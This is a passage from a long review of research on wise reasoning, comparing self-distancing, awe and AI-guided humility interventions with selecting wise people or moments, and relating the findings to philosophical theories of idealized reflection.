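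The third-person group's scores rose, while the first-person group's hardly changed. The difference between these changes was statistically clear but small, equivalent to a correlation of .084, or less than 1 percent of the variance in the ratings. After the training, the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. The third-person group had started slightly lower and finished slightly higher, by about the same amount judging by the published statistics, so perhaps half of its relative gain was a recovery from an unusually low start.

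The third-person group improved in intellectual humility, attention to others' perspectives and attempts to resolve the conflict, but not in recognizing change or looking for compromise.

#### The shorter experiment

The second experiment was larger and gave a clearer result. In it, 406 Americans and Canadians recruited online kept diaries for one week. A third group wrote without any instruction about pronouns. Participants wrote the final essay one day after the diary ended.

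| Instruction | Change in wise-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| third person | 0.31 |
| first person | 0.16 |
| none | 0.13 |

All three groups improved, so about half of the third-person group's gain probably came from keeping any diary or from writing the second essay after some practice. This time, though, the third-person group finished significantly ahead of the other two, by a difference again equivalent to a correlation of about .08.

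Grossmann and colleagues call the effects of their training small to moderate, with correlations of up to .27. The largest was for the third-person group's improvement in considering others' perspectives, on which both comparison groups also improved by .21. Every group kept a diary, so the researchers can't tell how much the writing itself contributed.

The training only partly became a habit. On the one day a week when participants in the longer experiment wrote without instructions, the third-person group used their own name or "he" or "she" for 16 percent of references to themselves, compared with 6 percent in the other group. Nobody did so in the laboratory essays. The researchers looked for and found a subtler change in those essays, a shift from words like "me" to words like "us", but it accounted for only about 14 percent of the third-person group's improvement, leaving most of it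 unexplained.

Third-person pronouns probably don't help on their own. Grossmann and colleagues ran another experiment on people who talk about themselves in the third person to impress others, as a politician might, and concluded that this use is less likely to help. They also wrote in 2021 that their diary results needed independent replication before people could be confident in them.

### Awe

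Awe might create distance without any instruction. People feel it in front of something vast and hard to take in, such as a mountain range, and it tends to make their own concerns seem small. Cheng and colleagues asked 321 adults in China to recall and describe either an experience of awe or an ordinary activity such as walking or eating. Participants then thought about a conflict of their own or a friend's and filled in the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale.

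| Recalled experience | Own conflict | Friend's conflict |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| awe | 3.97 | 4.16 |

Awe raised scores for friends' conflicts by 0.14 points. Scores for people's own conflicts were slightly lower after awe, but that difference could easily be chance. So awe created Solomon's paradox in a group that hadn't shown it.

Cheng and colleagues had predicted that people in a state of awe would reason more wisely about friends' conflicts than about their own. But the result fits poorly with the idea that awe works by turning attention away from the self, because people should then have gained most on their own conflicts, where self-concern gets in the way. Participants who had recalled an ordinary event already averaged above 4 out of 5, which may have left little room to improve. Still, a method that makes people wiser on average may not make them wiser about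 problems in which they have a stake.

### Twelve minutes with an AI system

Distancing and awe work indirectly, because people aren't told to be humble. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, taught intellectual humility openly, through typed conversations between 200 American adults and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Another 200 talked with the same model about health care, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

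The lesson had three stages of about four minutes each. Participants first explained in their own words what intellectual humility is. They then applied it to example situations, and finally made up or recalled situations where it helps or where its absence causes trouble. The researchers had the model reply briefly to each answer and ask one open question that built on it.

Participants filled in a six-item questionnaire about how intellectually humble they are in general before the conversation, right after it and two weeks later. On its seven-point scale, the taught group gained 0.26 points and the other group 0.07. This 0.19-point difference was the same two weeks later, when 346 people had completed all three questionnaires. Mahjabin and Baten also found that scores rose by more than measurement error would normally explain for 14.5 percent of the taught group and 4.5 percent of the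 other group.

Mahjabin and Baten report a standardized effect of 0.46, but this measures the extra gain against the spread of people's gains, which was narrow. Most effects in this section are measured against the spread of people's scores. On that basis, the effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, smaller than the effects of distancing in the imagined betrayals.

Even so, a lasting change after twelve minutes would be impressive, because longer programs have done worse. Mahjabin and Baten cite a five-week philosophy course that introduced students to intellectual humility but did not consistently raise it, and a week-long philosophy summer camp that produced no measurable gain.

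The main doubt is whether participants learned to reason more wisely or only learned which answers were the good ones. The model taught them to be aware of the limits of their knowledge, open to opposing views and willing to change their minds, and the questionnaire asked about those same three things. Someone who had just spent twelve minutes explaining why humility is good would know how to answer, and could easily remember two weeks later. The comparison group had learned nothing about the subject, so comparing the two groups can't rule this out.

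Mahjabin and Baten reply that behavior would be an unreliable guide too. A person who stays polite in an argument may be humble, or may just dislike conflict. They also point out that scores on such questionnaires correlate with behavior such as looking for more information. But this correlation holds for people who haven't had the lesson, and may not hold for someone whose score went up because of it. Asking the same people about a specific disagreement during those two weeks would have been a better test, though it would still rely on self-report.

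### How long the effects last and where they apply

Apart from the diary experiments, the distancing and awe experiments measured reasoning in the same session as the instruction. The diary experiments measured it a day or a week after training, and the AI experiment measured it after two weeks. A month after the longer diary experiment, people trained in the third person reported warmer feelings toward the other party in new conflicts, but this result concerns feelings rather than reasoning. Smith and colleagues found that unusual self-distancing predicted more wise reasoning three months later, but they had not assigned people to distance themselves.

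Short-lived effects would be a serious problem for a school or workplace that hoped to change people permanently. They are less of a problem for a theory of idealized reflection, which can specify that people receive the instruction again each time they reflect. But the theory would then depend on the instruction still working the hundredth time, and the diaries don't show whether it does. Participants completed about nine exercises in the month-long experiment and six diary entries in the week-long one, so the amount of practice was similar.

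The worry that people only learned what to say applies less to the diary results than to the AI result. The diary instructions dealt with pronouns and didn't mention humility or compromise. In the longer experiment, raters couldn't have recognized trained participants by their use of the third person, because nobody used it in those essays. But the diary effects were much smaller than the effects of distancing within a single session. Part of the larger effects may come from people guessing what the experimenter wanted to hear, or distancing may work well during a task and mostly wear off afterward.

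Nearly all of these experiments concern problems between people who know each other. Grossmann and colleagues say they don't know whether diary training would help with political disputes, conflicts between groups or financial decisions. The career and election experiments suggest that distancing can help with some other problems, at least soon after people are told to do it, but they had only 111 participants in total.

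The questions in idealized reflection are even less like a quarrel with a brother. Someone asking how much weight to give to their own happiness, or to people not yet born, may have no opponent whose side they've neglected and no compromise to look for. They may also have no immediate personal stake, and so already have much of the distance that the instructions try to create. None of the distancing experiments asked people what is worth valuing, so it's unclear whether Jonas would think any better about that question if he asked himself what Jonas thinks.

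## How much is gained by choosing people, moments or conditions

Wise reasoning varies more within people than between them, but it doesn't follow that a theory of idealized reflection would do better to induce wise states than to select wise people. Researchers have drawn milder conclusions. An entry on intellectual humility in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science infers from the trait's large variability within people that the situations that promote it deserve attention. A University of Waterloo release carried by Neuroscience News suggests finding the situations that promote wisdom and recreating them, which is reasonable advice.

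The amount of within-person variance doesn't determine how much can be gained by inducing wiser reasoning, as two hypothetical groups show. In the first, everyone's scores swing widely from day to day for reasons nobody can control. All the variance lies within people, but trying to induce wiser reasoning gains nothing. In the second, everyone scores 2 out of 5 every day because nobody ever steps back from their own quarrels, and one sentence of advice would raise them all to 4. That is a gain of two points even though the within-person variance is zero. A diary study measures how scores vary under the conditions people happen to meet, and an instruction may create conditions they rarely meet.

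Comparing the gains from choosing people, moments or conditions requires a common unit. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for wise reasoning, so the figures below are a worked illustration, not a research finding. The unit is the standard deviation of single-occasion scores across a whole group. The calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves, that everyone's scores vary equally around their own average, and that a wiser person has the same advantage in every kind of situation (no person-by-situation interaction).

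### Choosing people

Breeders have worked out the mathematics of selection in detail because they have to choose animals and plants using noisy measurements. They start with the selection intensity, i, which is how far the chosen group's average score lies above everyone's average, in standard deviations of that score. *Appendix*, on the Dutch agricultural education site Groen Kennisnet, gives an intensity of 1.755 for the top 10 percent and 2.665 for the top 1 percent. According to the same site's *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, these values apply to any normally distributed trait, so they can be used for wisdom as well as milk yield.

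The chosen people won't keep their whole lead, because some of them were just having a good day. What remains on a new occasion depends on the correlation between the screening score and the new score. If r is the intraclass correlation and R the reliability of the screening, the screening score correlates √R with people's long-run averages, and those correlate √r with a new occasion. This gives

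gain = i * sqrt(r*R)

Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch derive the breeders' version in their textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*. They count only what parents pass on to offspring, whereas here everything lasting about a person counts.

If r is .20, as in the German diary, one screening day has a reliability of .20, and choosing the top 10 percent of people gives a gain of 1.755 × .20, or 0.35 standard deviations. Screening for nine days raises the reliability to .69 and the gain to 0.65 standard deviations. In the group of Ana, Ben and Carla, where a standard deviation was about 1.6 points, the nine-day gain would be roughly one point on the five-point scale.

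Walsh and Lynch also simulate 20 individuals with an r of .20. The five with the highest single scores averaged 11.2 points above the whole group. If these were wisdom scores, only a fifth of that lead, about 2.2 points, should last. Choosing by the average of five scores replaced two of the five individuals and gave a smaller lead, 5.4 points, but about 3.0 of those should last, which makes the second group the better choice.

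Taking more reports from each person isn't always the best use of effort, though. Suppose researchers can collect 500 reports and need 50 people. They could take one report from each of 500 people and keep the top tenth, for a gain of 0.35. If they took five reports from each of 100 people, they would have to keep half, for a gain of only 0.27. But if they needed just five people, five reports each would be better, with a gain of about 0.69 compared with 0.53 for one report each.

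#### Forecasters

The best real-world test of choosing people by repeated measurement comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, in which volunteers estimated the probability of geopolitical events. The winning strategy, described in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015), was to put each year's top performers in elite teams. These "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions over two years.

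A forecaster's accuracy on one question is a poor guide to their accuracy on another. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports a study that randomly split the questions each of 515 forecasters had answered into two halves, which averaged about 21.5 questions each. Accuracy on the two halves correlated .75. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a correlation of only about .12 between two single questions, lower than any of the estimates for wise reasoning. This figure is rough because some forecasters answered many more questions than others. Choosing people can still help, even though differences between forecasters explain little of the variance in accuracy on single questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions and keeping the top 2 percent. On these figures, that group should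 beat the average forecaster by about 0.8 standard deviations on each new question.

It is less clear how long such a lead lasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of .65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status, and AI Impacts notes some regression to the mean. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite lower correlations, .37 and .44, between leaderboard ranks in successive seasons. Mellers and colleagues call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". Superforecasters worked in elite teams, so good teammates may have helped them stay accurate.

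Tournament organizers can also check forecasts against what happened. A panel choosing wise people would have no such check and would depend on raters or self-reports, so it could end up choosing people who only sound wise.

#### Screening without a record

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that psychological tests helped predict accuracy early in a tournament, when forecasters had little or no track record, and that past performance became the better predictor as their records grew.

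Wisdom questionnaires could also be used to choose people. The expected gain from any screening method is i, the selected group's average screening score in standard deviations above the mean, times the correlation between screening scores and wise reasoning on a new occasion. Ardelt's scale correlated .26 with ratings of how wisely people discussed a past conflict, so choosing the top 10 percent on the scale should gain about 0.46 standard deviations. Choosing by one rated interview, which correlates about .30 with another, should gain 0.53. A questionnaire is therefore almost as useful as an interview and much cheaper. Zachry and colleagues found that students' average humility across their daily reports correlated strongly with their scores on a general humility questionnaire. This is encouraging, but the correlation could partly reflect people flattering themselves on both.

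Selecting people on measures that explain a small share of the variance can still produce a useful gain, because the gain depends on the square root of that share. Grossmann mentions a 1998 study in which standard measures of intelligence and personality explained 14 percent of the variance in wise thinking, a correlation of .37. Choosing the top 10 percent of people on the best combination of those measures would raise average wise thinking by about 0.66 standard deviations. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a combination fitted to one group usually predicts less well in another.

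### Choosing moments

A third option is to have everyone think about a question on many occasions and count only the conclusions from each person's best-scoring tenth of those occasions. The within-person standard deviation is √(1 − r), or 0.89 when r is .20, so the chosen moments would score 1.755 × 0.89 = 1.57 above average.

That is the true gain only if all the within-person variance is real. High scores partly reflect lucky errors, so selecting the highest scores overstates the gain, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns language models that try out changes to themselves, shows that the expected true gain is the measured gain times the share of the variance that is real. If half of the within-person variance is error, which is possible for the short diary questionnaire, the gain falls to 0.78. Better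 scoring, such as averaging several raters, could raise it to at most 1.11.

The gain therefore depends heavily on who scores the reasoning. People's own reports of how they had just reasoned correlated only about .19 with raters' judgments. If the same correlation holds within people, someone who keeps the tenth of their conclusions that felt wisest will gain about 0.3 standard deviations in rated wisdom.

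Choosing moments in advance is harder still. In the study by Zachry and colleagues, six features of the situation probably explained about 14 percent of the within-person variance in humility. Scheduling reflection for the most favorable tenth of situations would gain about 0.5, provided the features predict humility and people can find such situations when they want them.

### The three compared

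The gain from inducing wiser reasoning is the effect size in an experiment. Researchers usually divide effects by the spread of participants' scores on one occasion, so the unit is roughly the same. Self-distancing improved reasoning about imagined betrayals in people's own lives by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. Keeping a diary in the third person improved later reasoning by about 0.16 standard deviations (r = .08). The table also includes an r of .41 from the study of students' humility.

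| Method | Gain if r = .20 | Gain if r = .41 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of people, one screening occasion | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Top 10% of people, nine occasions | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Top 1% of people, one occasion | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| Top 1% of people, nine occasions | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Best 10% of moments, all variation real | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| Best 10% of moments, half of it error | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-distancing during the task | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
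| Third-person diary beforehand | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In both columns, wise reasoning varies more within people than between them, but no method is best in every case. When r is .20, an instruction with an effect of 0.7 does slightly better than picking the top tenth of people after nine days, but an instruction with an effect of 0.3 does worse than picking them after one day. When r is .41, picking the top tenth after nine days does better than any instruction in the table. It also does better than picking moments if half of the variation is error.

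Selecting people is worthwhile when there are many candidates, there is plenty of time to screen them, and good reasoning will be needed at times nobody can schedule. Choosing moments requires a question that can wait and a scorer who can recognize the better answers. Using an instruction to induce wise reasoning requires neither screening nor scoring, so it suits groups whose members are already fixed, such as a family or a jury. But the gain depends entirely on whether the instruction works for the question being considered.

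Someone could combine all three by picking the top tenth of people after nine days, having them distance themselves, and keeping their best tenth of moments. If distancing is worth 0.3, half of the within-person variance is error, and the gains add up, the total would be about 1.7. The real total would probably be smaller, because wise people may already step back from their problems without being told to, and if distancing mainly prevents bad days, it leaves less variation among moments to exploit.

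Forecasting is again a precedent, because the organizers both picked good forecasters and improved their surroundings. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters who completed optional training were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate. Some of that gap exists because better forecasters choose to train, but the researchers who found the gap argued from additional experiments that the training itself caused most of it.

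### When the assumptions fail

If people have different strengths, as Gita and Hugo did, the gain from selecting people depends on which situations the screening covers. Scores on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale correlated .29 between conflicts in different kinds of relationship, and .48 over two years when people could describe a similar conflict again. Picking the top tenth of scorers would gain about 0.51 standard deviations in the first case and 0.84 in the second. A panel screened on family quarrels might therefore be a good choice for family quarrels but a much weaker one for questions about what is worth valuing.

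Differences in how much people vary matter most for choosing moments, because selecting each person's best moments favors erratic people. Someone who averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1 will average about 4.3 in their best tenth of moments, while a steadier person who averages 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 will average only 4.1. Some evidence suggests that high and low scorers vary about equally. Wagner and Gander tested whether people's general levels of 24 character strengths predicted how much those strengths varied from day to day, and the largest standardized coefficient was only 0.08. Perspective, the strength closest to wisdom, was one of the two with that coefficient, and people high in it varied slightly more than others, whereas they would be expected to vary less if wise people had unusually few bad days.

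The calculation also fixes the share of people chosen. A panel might instead admit everyone above a set score, and *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows that noisier screening can then raise the chosen group's average. Suppose the cut-off lies two standard deviations below the mean of people's true levels. Perfect screening admits 98 percent of people, who average 0.06 standard deviations above the mean. If the screening contains as much error as real variation, it admits only 92 percent, who average 0.11 above. The noise makes the selection stricter, but it also turns away more people who deserved to pass.

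#### Very rare people

A theory of idealized reflection could select people much more strictly than a diary study could. Groen Kennisnet's table gives a selection intensity of 3.960 for the top 0.01 percent, or one person in 10,000. With an r of .20 and nine screening days, choosing such people should produce a gain of about 1.5, close to the best result for choosing moments. If people's long-run averages were known perfectly, the gain would be about 1.8.

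These figures depend on the far end of the bell curve, where researchers have almost no data. A study of 152 people, like the diary study by Grossmann and colleagues, has about a 1.5 percent chance of including someone as rare as one in 10,000. The 4,463 participants in tests of the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale probably included 40 or 50 people from the top 1 percent, but few gave enough reports to be identified. Exceptional people could be far wiser than the formula implies if the distribution has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, but searching for them would be mostly wasted effort if the tail is shorter.

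The gain also depends on how much the candidates vary. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argue that what matters in hiring is the variation among all applicants, which is larger than the variation among people already in the job. Likewise, a theory that could choose from all of humanity would have a wider range of candidates than one limited to a class of psychology students.

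Grossmann told Evidence-Based Wisdom that even typical exemplars of wisdom are wiser in some contexts than in others, as other people are. He cited his experiments with Kross, but the participants were students and ordinary American adults. Glück's interviews with Austrians nominated as wise are more relevant, but 47 people with a local reputation for wisdom can't show how the wisest person in 10,000 would reason from day to day.

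## Whether idealized reflection should specify people or states

The gains from choosing people, moments or conditions measure how much wiser the reasoning could become. A theory of idealized reflection must also specify whose values the reasoning serves. Carla might think about Ana's life more wisely than Ana usually does, and still want things for her that Ana doesn't care about.

Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes a pattern that many such theories share. On a standard account of color, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Similarly, on these theories, something is good if it would look good to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Philosophers have specified the person and the conditions in very different ways.

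Whether idealized reflection should specify people or states depends on whether good reflection discovers what is good or makes it good. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire something only if it is good. On that view, reflection is a way to find out what is good, so it makes sense to rely on the best reasoner available, whoever that is. Other philosophers think something is good for a person only because that person would want it after good reflection. On their view, a better reasoner can't take the person's place, because the two might want different things even after reflecting well.

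### How existing theories fill in the blanks

John Rawls specified both people and states. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for principles to settle conflicts between people's interests. He proposed collecting the "considered judgments" of "competent judges" and then finding principles that would lead to the same judgments.

A competent judge is at least normally intelligent, but needn't be brilliant. They know the facts of the case and what an average person could reasonably be expected to know about the world. They are reasonable, meaning that they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when someone offers a new argument, and try to allow for their own biases. They have sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, because they have lived with similar ones or can imagine them, and they treat each interest as carefully as if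 it were their own. Reasonableness and sympathetic knowledge, as described here, come close to what psychologists now call wise reasoning.

Rawls didn't select judges for holding the right principles, because he wanted to use their decisions to test principles. He also ruled out selecting them by race, class or group membership, a practice he considered a mark of ideology.

Even a competent judge's decisions count only if they meet seven conditions.

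| Condition on the judgment | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for deciding either way | fear distorts judgment |
| The judge doesn't stand to gain personally | so does partiality |
| The conflict is real, and preferably familiar and not too difficult | people have had a chance to think about such problems |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides | without the facts, a just decision is luck |
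| The judge feels certain | judgments that seem wrong even to the judge are less useful to study |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times | disagreement among them undermines confidence |
| The judge hasn't consciously applied an ethical principle | otherwise the judgment can't test the principle |

Most of these conditions are meant to pick out occasions when a competent judge is likely to exercise good habits of thought. Jonas, for example, could judge his neighbor's inheritance dispute but not his own. The demand for certainty fits less well with research on wisdom, because someone who reasons wisely about a hard case may still be unsure at the end, and Rawls would exclude that person's judgment.

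Linda Zagzebski specifies the person and says much less about the conditions. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), she compares the phrase "good person" with the word "water". People could point to water and talk about it long before anyone knew its chemical composition. She argues that we can likewise point to people we admire after reflection, say that a good person is someone like them, and then study them to learn what makes them admirable. This is selecting in a pure form, and the risk is that we select the wrong people. One of Zagzebski's main examples was Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. In 2020, the year after his death, L'Arche announced that an inquiry had found he had sexually abused six women. Zagzebski accepts that admiration can be mistaken, but a theory that relies on admirable people needs a way to find such mistakes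 in time.

Peter Railton and Michael Smith both imagine the same person reasoning better. In two articles from 1986, Railton argued that what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

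Smith defends a similar account of what people have reason to do, and he emphasizes that the ideal self gives advice rather than setting an example. In a case he adapts from Gary Watson, a man has just lost a humiliating game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm, rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry man gets that close, he may lash out, so his ideal self would advise him to leave. This distinction matters if a person's states vary, because someone may not be in a wise state when they act on a wise conclusion.

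Both accounts amplify the person whose life is in question, whether or not that person is wise. Smith also expects all fully rational people to agree about what to want in any given situation, and if he is right, the choice of person won't affect the result.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to everyone at once. It proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI system, which would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The first two changes amplify everyone, while the third is closer to inducing. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes hatred is never a good enough reason to kill. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky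 doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. Unlike a minute of self-distancing, this change is meant to last.

Other theories mainly specify the state a person reflects in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes David Hume's view that anyone can set aside their own interests in imagination and judge from an impartial point of view. According to Norlin, Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

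| Theory | Who reflects | Under what conditions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | competent judges | informed, with nothing to fear or gain | selects people, then selects their judgments |
| Zagzebski | admirable people | mostly left open | selects |
| Railton and Smith | the person concerned | full information, no mistakes in reasoning | amplifies |
| Yudkowsky | everyone | more knowledge and thought, closer to their own ideals | amplifies, partly induces |
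| Hume | anyone | an impartial point of view | induces |
| Rosati | the person concerned | no distress, available information | induces |

### The case for inducing

Inducing a wiser state in each person lets their own values shape the reflection. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces theories that base a person's good on their desires to the intuition that the goals by which we judge a life shouldn't be completely alien to the person living it. If Ana loves risky mountain climbing and Carla doesn't see the point, a panel of people like Carla may conclude that Ana should give it up. A calmer, better-informed Ana might reach the same conclusion, but she would at least have given her love of climbing proper weight.

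Specifying states also avoids having to agree on a list of wise people. Yudkowsky considers giving more weight to the wise and strongly dislikes the idea. If the designers of the process define wisdom, they impose their own values through the people they choose. As a test, he imagines that the designers are terrorists who put their own wise men in charge. The wise can't decide who is wise either, because we'd need to know who they were before we could ask them. He would rather start from everyone's present judgment, work out how each person would define wisdom if they knew more, and repeat the process from there. If even the best people aren't good enough, they will need improving too, and then he sees no reason not to improve everyone.

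People still disagree when a theory specifies states, because somebody has to say which states are wise. A believer who thinks doubting scripture is a sin may not accept intellectual humility as part of wisdom. But people find it easier to recognize their own bad states than to accept someone else's authority. A mother who shouted at her son last night may well agree this morning that she reasoned badly, without believing anyone else is wiser.

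Finally, inducing wise reasoning addresses the lapses that remain even when wise people are selected, since good conditions can help a wise person as well as an ordinary one.

### The case for selecting or amplifying

People do differ in how wisely they reason on average, and an instruction that works for a few minutes may not make up the difference. Wisdom also includes knowledge that no brief change of mindset can supply. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of strategy for problems that have no calculable answer. Object-level strategies, which include rules of thumb, stories about how events will unfold, and formal methods, are used to generate suggestions about what to do. Metacognitive strategies are used to manage those suggestions by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting advice, and checking that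 the result makes sense.

In one of their examples, Daphne, a leading cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. Her humility is useful because she and her colleague both know a lot about medicine. The same humility in two people who know nothing about medicine would only help them realize they should call a doctor. Self-distancing can improve how people manage what they know, but it can't give them expertise they lack.

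Specifying a state also doesn't ensure good motives. Johnson and colleagues note that most models of wisdom include concern for others and for the common good, but a cruel man who steps back from his anger may just plan his revenge better. Amplifying has the same weakness, since more time and information would also help him plan. Someone worried about motives therefore has a reason to select people before improving their reasoning.

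Someone must also judge which state suits which question. Psychological distance seems to help with quarrels, but a person deciding how much another's grief should count may need to feel some of it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks why a theory should prefer calm reflection to emotional reflection, and thinks the answer depends on values that the theory was supposed to provide. Johnson and colleagues count knowing when a familiar strategy fits a new situation as part of wisdom. If they are right, wise people are needed to choose the conditions for everyone else's reflection.

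Even people who want to include everyone may need to select someone. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would review the predicted outcome and either allow or stop it. If the whole plan failed, he would consider basing it on a generic person with an initial push toward altruism, or on an imaginary civilization drawn from the nicest people.

These arguments support giving selected people a limited role in designing and checking the process more strongly than they support letting those people decide what everyone else values. Similarly, a doctor can recognize that a patient is too feverish to make a decision without making it for them.

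### Counting only judgments made in a wise state

A mixed theory would count any judgment made in a wise state, whoever made it. The invented scores of Ana, Ben and Carla show how this differs from selecting a person. Suppose each made one judgment a day for four days, and a judgment counts if its maker scored at least 4 out of 5 for wise reasoning that day. Three of Carla's judgments count, along with one of Ana's and one of Ben's, and the average score for these five is 4.6. If we had selected Carla and counted all four of her judgments, the average would have been 4, because we would have included one from a day when she scored 2.

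Wise people still have more influence under this rule, since Carla made three of the five accepted judgments. If that seems unfair, we could combine each person's accepted judgments into one view and give the three views equal weight. Carla's extra good days would then make her view more reliable without giving it more weight.

A fixed threshold would exclude someone who never scores above 3. A personal threshold, such as the best quarter of each person's judgments, would include everyone but accept some poor reasoning. The right choice depends on what the reflection is for. If it is meant to discover a good that doesn't depend on anyone's wants, a fixed threshold makes sense, because a poor judgment is weak evidence. If it is meant to show what is good for a particular person, a personal threshold is better, because excluding that person would defeat the purpose.

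Either way, somebody has to score the states. Observers could give higher scores to people who agree with them, which would bring back the problem of choosing authorities. So, as far as possible, observers should score how people reason without seeing what they conclude. For much the same reason, Rawls defined a competent judge without reference to the judge's conclusions.

The mixed theory fits the evidence on variation well, because it uses both the differences between people and the differences within them.

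### Simulating reflection from a fixed profile

Nobody can put everyone through years of ideal reflection, so using such a theory in practice would mean predicting what people would conclude. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system with a detailed model of each person's mind. Researchers and companies now simulate people much more simply, by giving a language model a persona (a written profile of someone's traits and attitudes) and having it answer as that person.

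In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) found that simulated people vary far too little from one situation to another. They used the Reddit posts that Harry and colleagues had scored for personality, and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 play each user from a fixed description. About 91 percent of the variance in the simulated scores lay between people, compared with about 1 percent in the real posts. When the prompt also mentioned the situation, the simulated figure was 80 percent.

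The 1 percent is hard to believe, since studies that ask people about their own behavior usually find much larger lasting differences between people. Harry and colleagues originally reported about 26 percent for the same posts, but they hadn't removed the within-person variation that carries over into averages. With only three posts per user, that variation alone would produce about 25 percent (one third divided by one and a third) even if the users didn't differ at all. The scores therefore seem to contain almost no lasting information about the users, which makes them a poor standard for judging simulations. But 80 to 91 percent is also far above the 19 to 41 percent found for wise reasoning and intellectual humility.

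If reflection were simulated this way, a simulated Jonas might be as wise about his mother's will as about the neighbor's inheritance. The simulation would contain few lapses to prevent and few especially wise moments to choose. Someone who trusted it would wrongly conclude that only the choice of person matters.

Harry and Feng also prove that a fixed persona can't reproduce individual differences in how people of the same general type respond to particular situations, however large the language model is. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that neither the persona nor the choice of situations contains information about those differences. A profile stating that Gita reasons wisely with colleagues but not with relatives would violate this assumption, and a model could use that information. The proof is a good reason to distrust profiles that list only general traits, but it doesn't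 rule out more detailed ones.

In Harry and Feng's alternative, the program first picks an identity that suits the situation, such as parent or employee, and the model then acts it out. This reduced the between-person share to 29 percent. But none of their methods captured how particular users differed from others of their type. The correlations with the real differences averaged less than .03.

An AI system could also guide real people's reflection, but it would need to detect what state they were in. Harry and colleagues gave three language models 127 questions along with one of six descriptions of the user, such as distressed or ambitious. Adding any description changed the answers, but the choice of description made little difference. These models, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, so newer ones may do better.

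Johnson and colleagues propose building wise metacognition into AI systems. They suggest that a wise system would check whether it had good reason to treat similar situations differently and reject strategies that were too inconsistent. If this worked, the system would still adapt to each situation but would have fewer lapses. It could then help people find missing facts or notice that two of their principles conflict. Their article is a proposal, however, and good metacognition wouldn't determine whose values the system should serve.

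### Brief states and long reflection

Wise states may last minutes, while ideal reflection might take years. Even if people return to a wise state each time they reflect, a long chain of reasoning gives them many chances to go wrong. Suppose reflection has 50 steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a lapse that spoils everything after it. The chance of finishing without a lapse is .95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent. If a later review catches four out of five lapses, the chance of finishing without an uncaught one is about 61 percent.

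The same calculation applies to selected people, who also have lapses. Long reflection therefore seems to depend at least as much on checking earlier conclusions as on being in a good state throughout. Rawls's condition that judgments stay the same at different times is one such check.

Checking has to stop somewhere, though. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He could always add more copies, more years or another layer of approval, and he sees no natural place to stop. This is a serious problem if the final answer is supposed to define what is good, but it matters less if people only want a better answer than they have now.

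### Revealing values or changing them

Putting someone in a different state may change what they value instead of revealing it. Rosati raises this problem for theories that rely on full information. Norlin illustrates it with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, her ideal self would need empathy. But if the actual woman has none, she may not care what that ideal self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

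Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self is possible. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity. Appreciating each life from the inside takes a different personality. Someone who could appreciate both might have no stable personality from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that a fully informed self is hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist.

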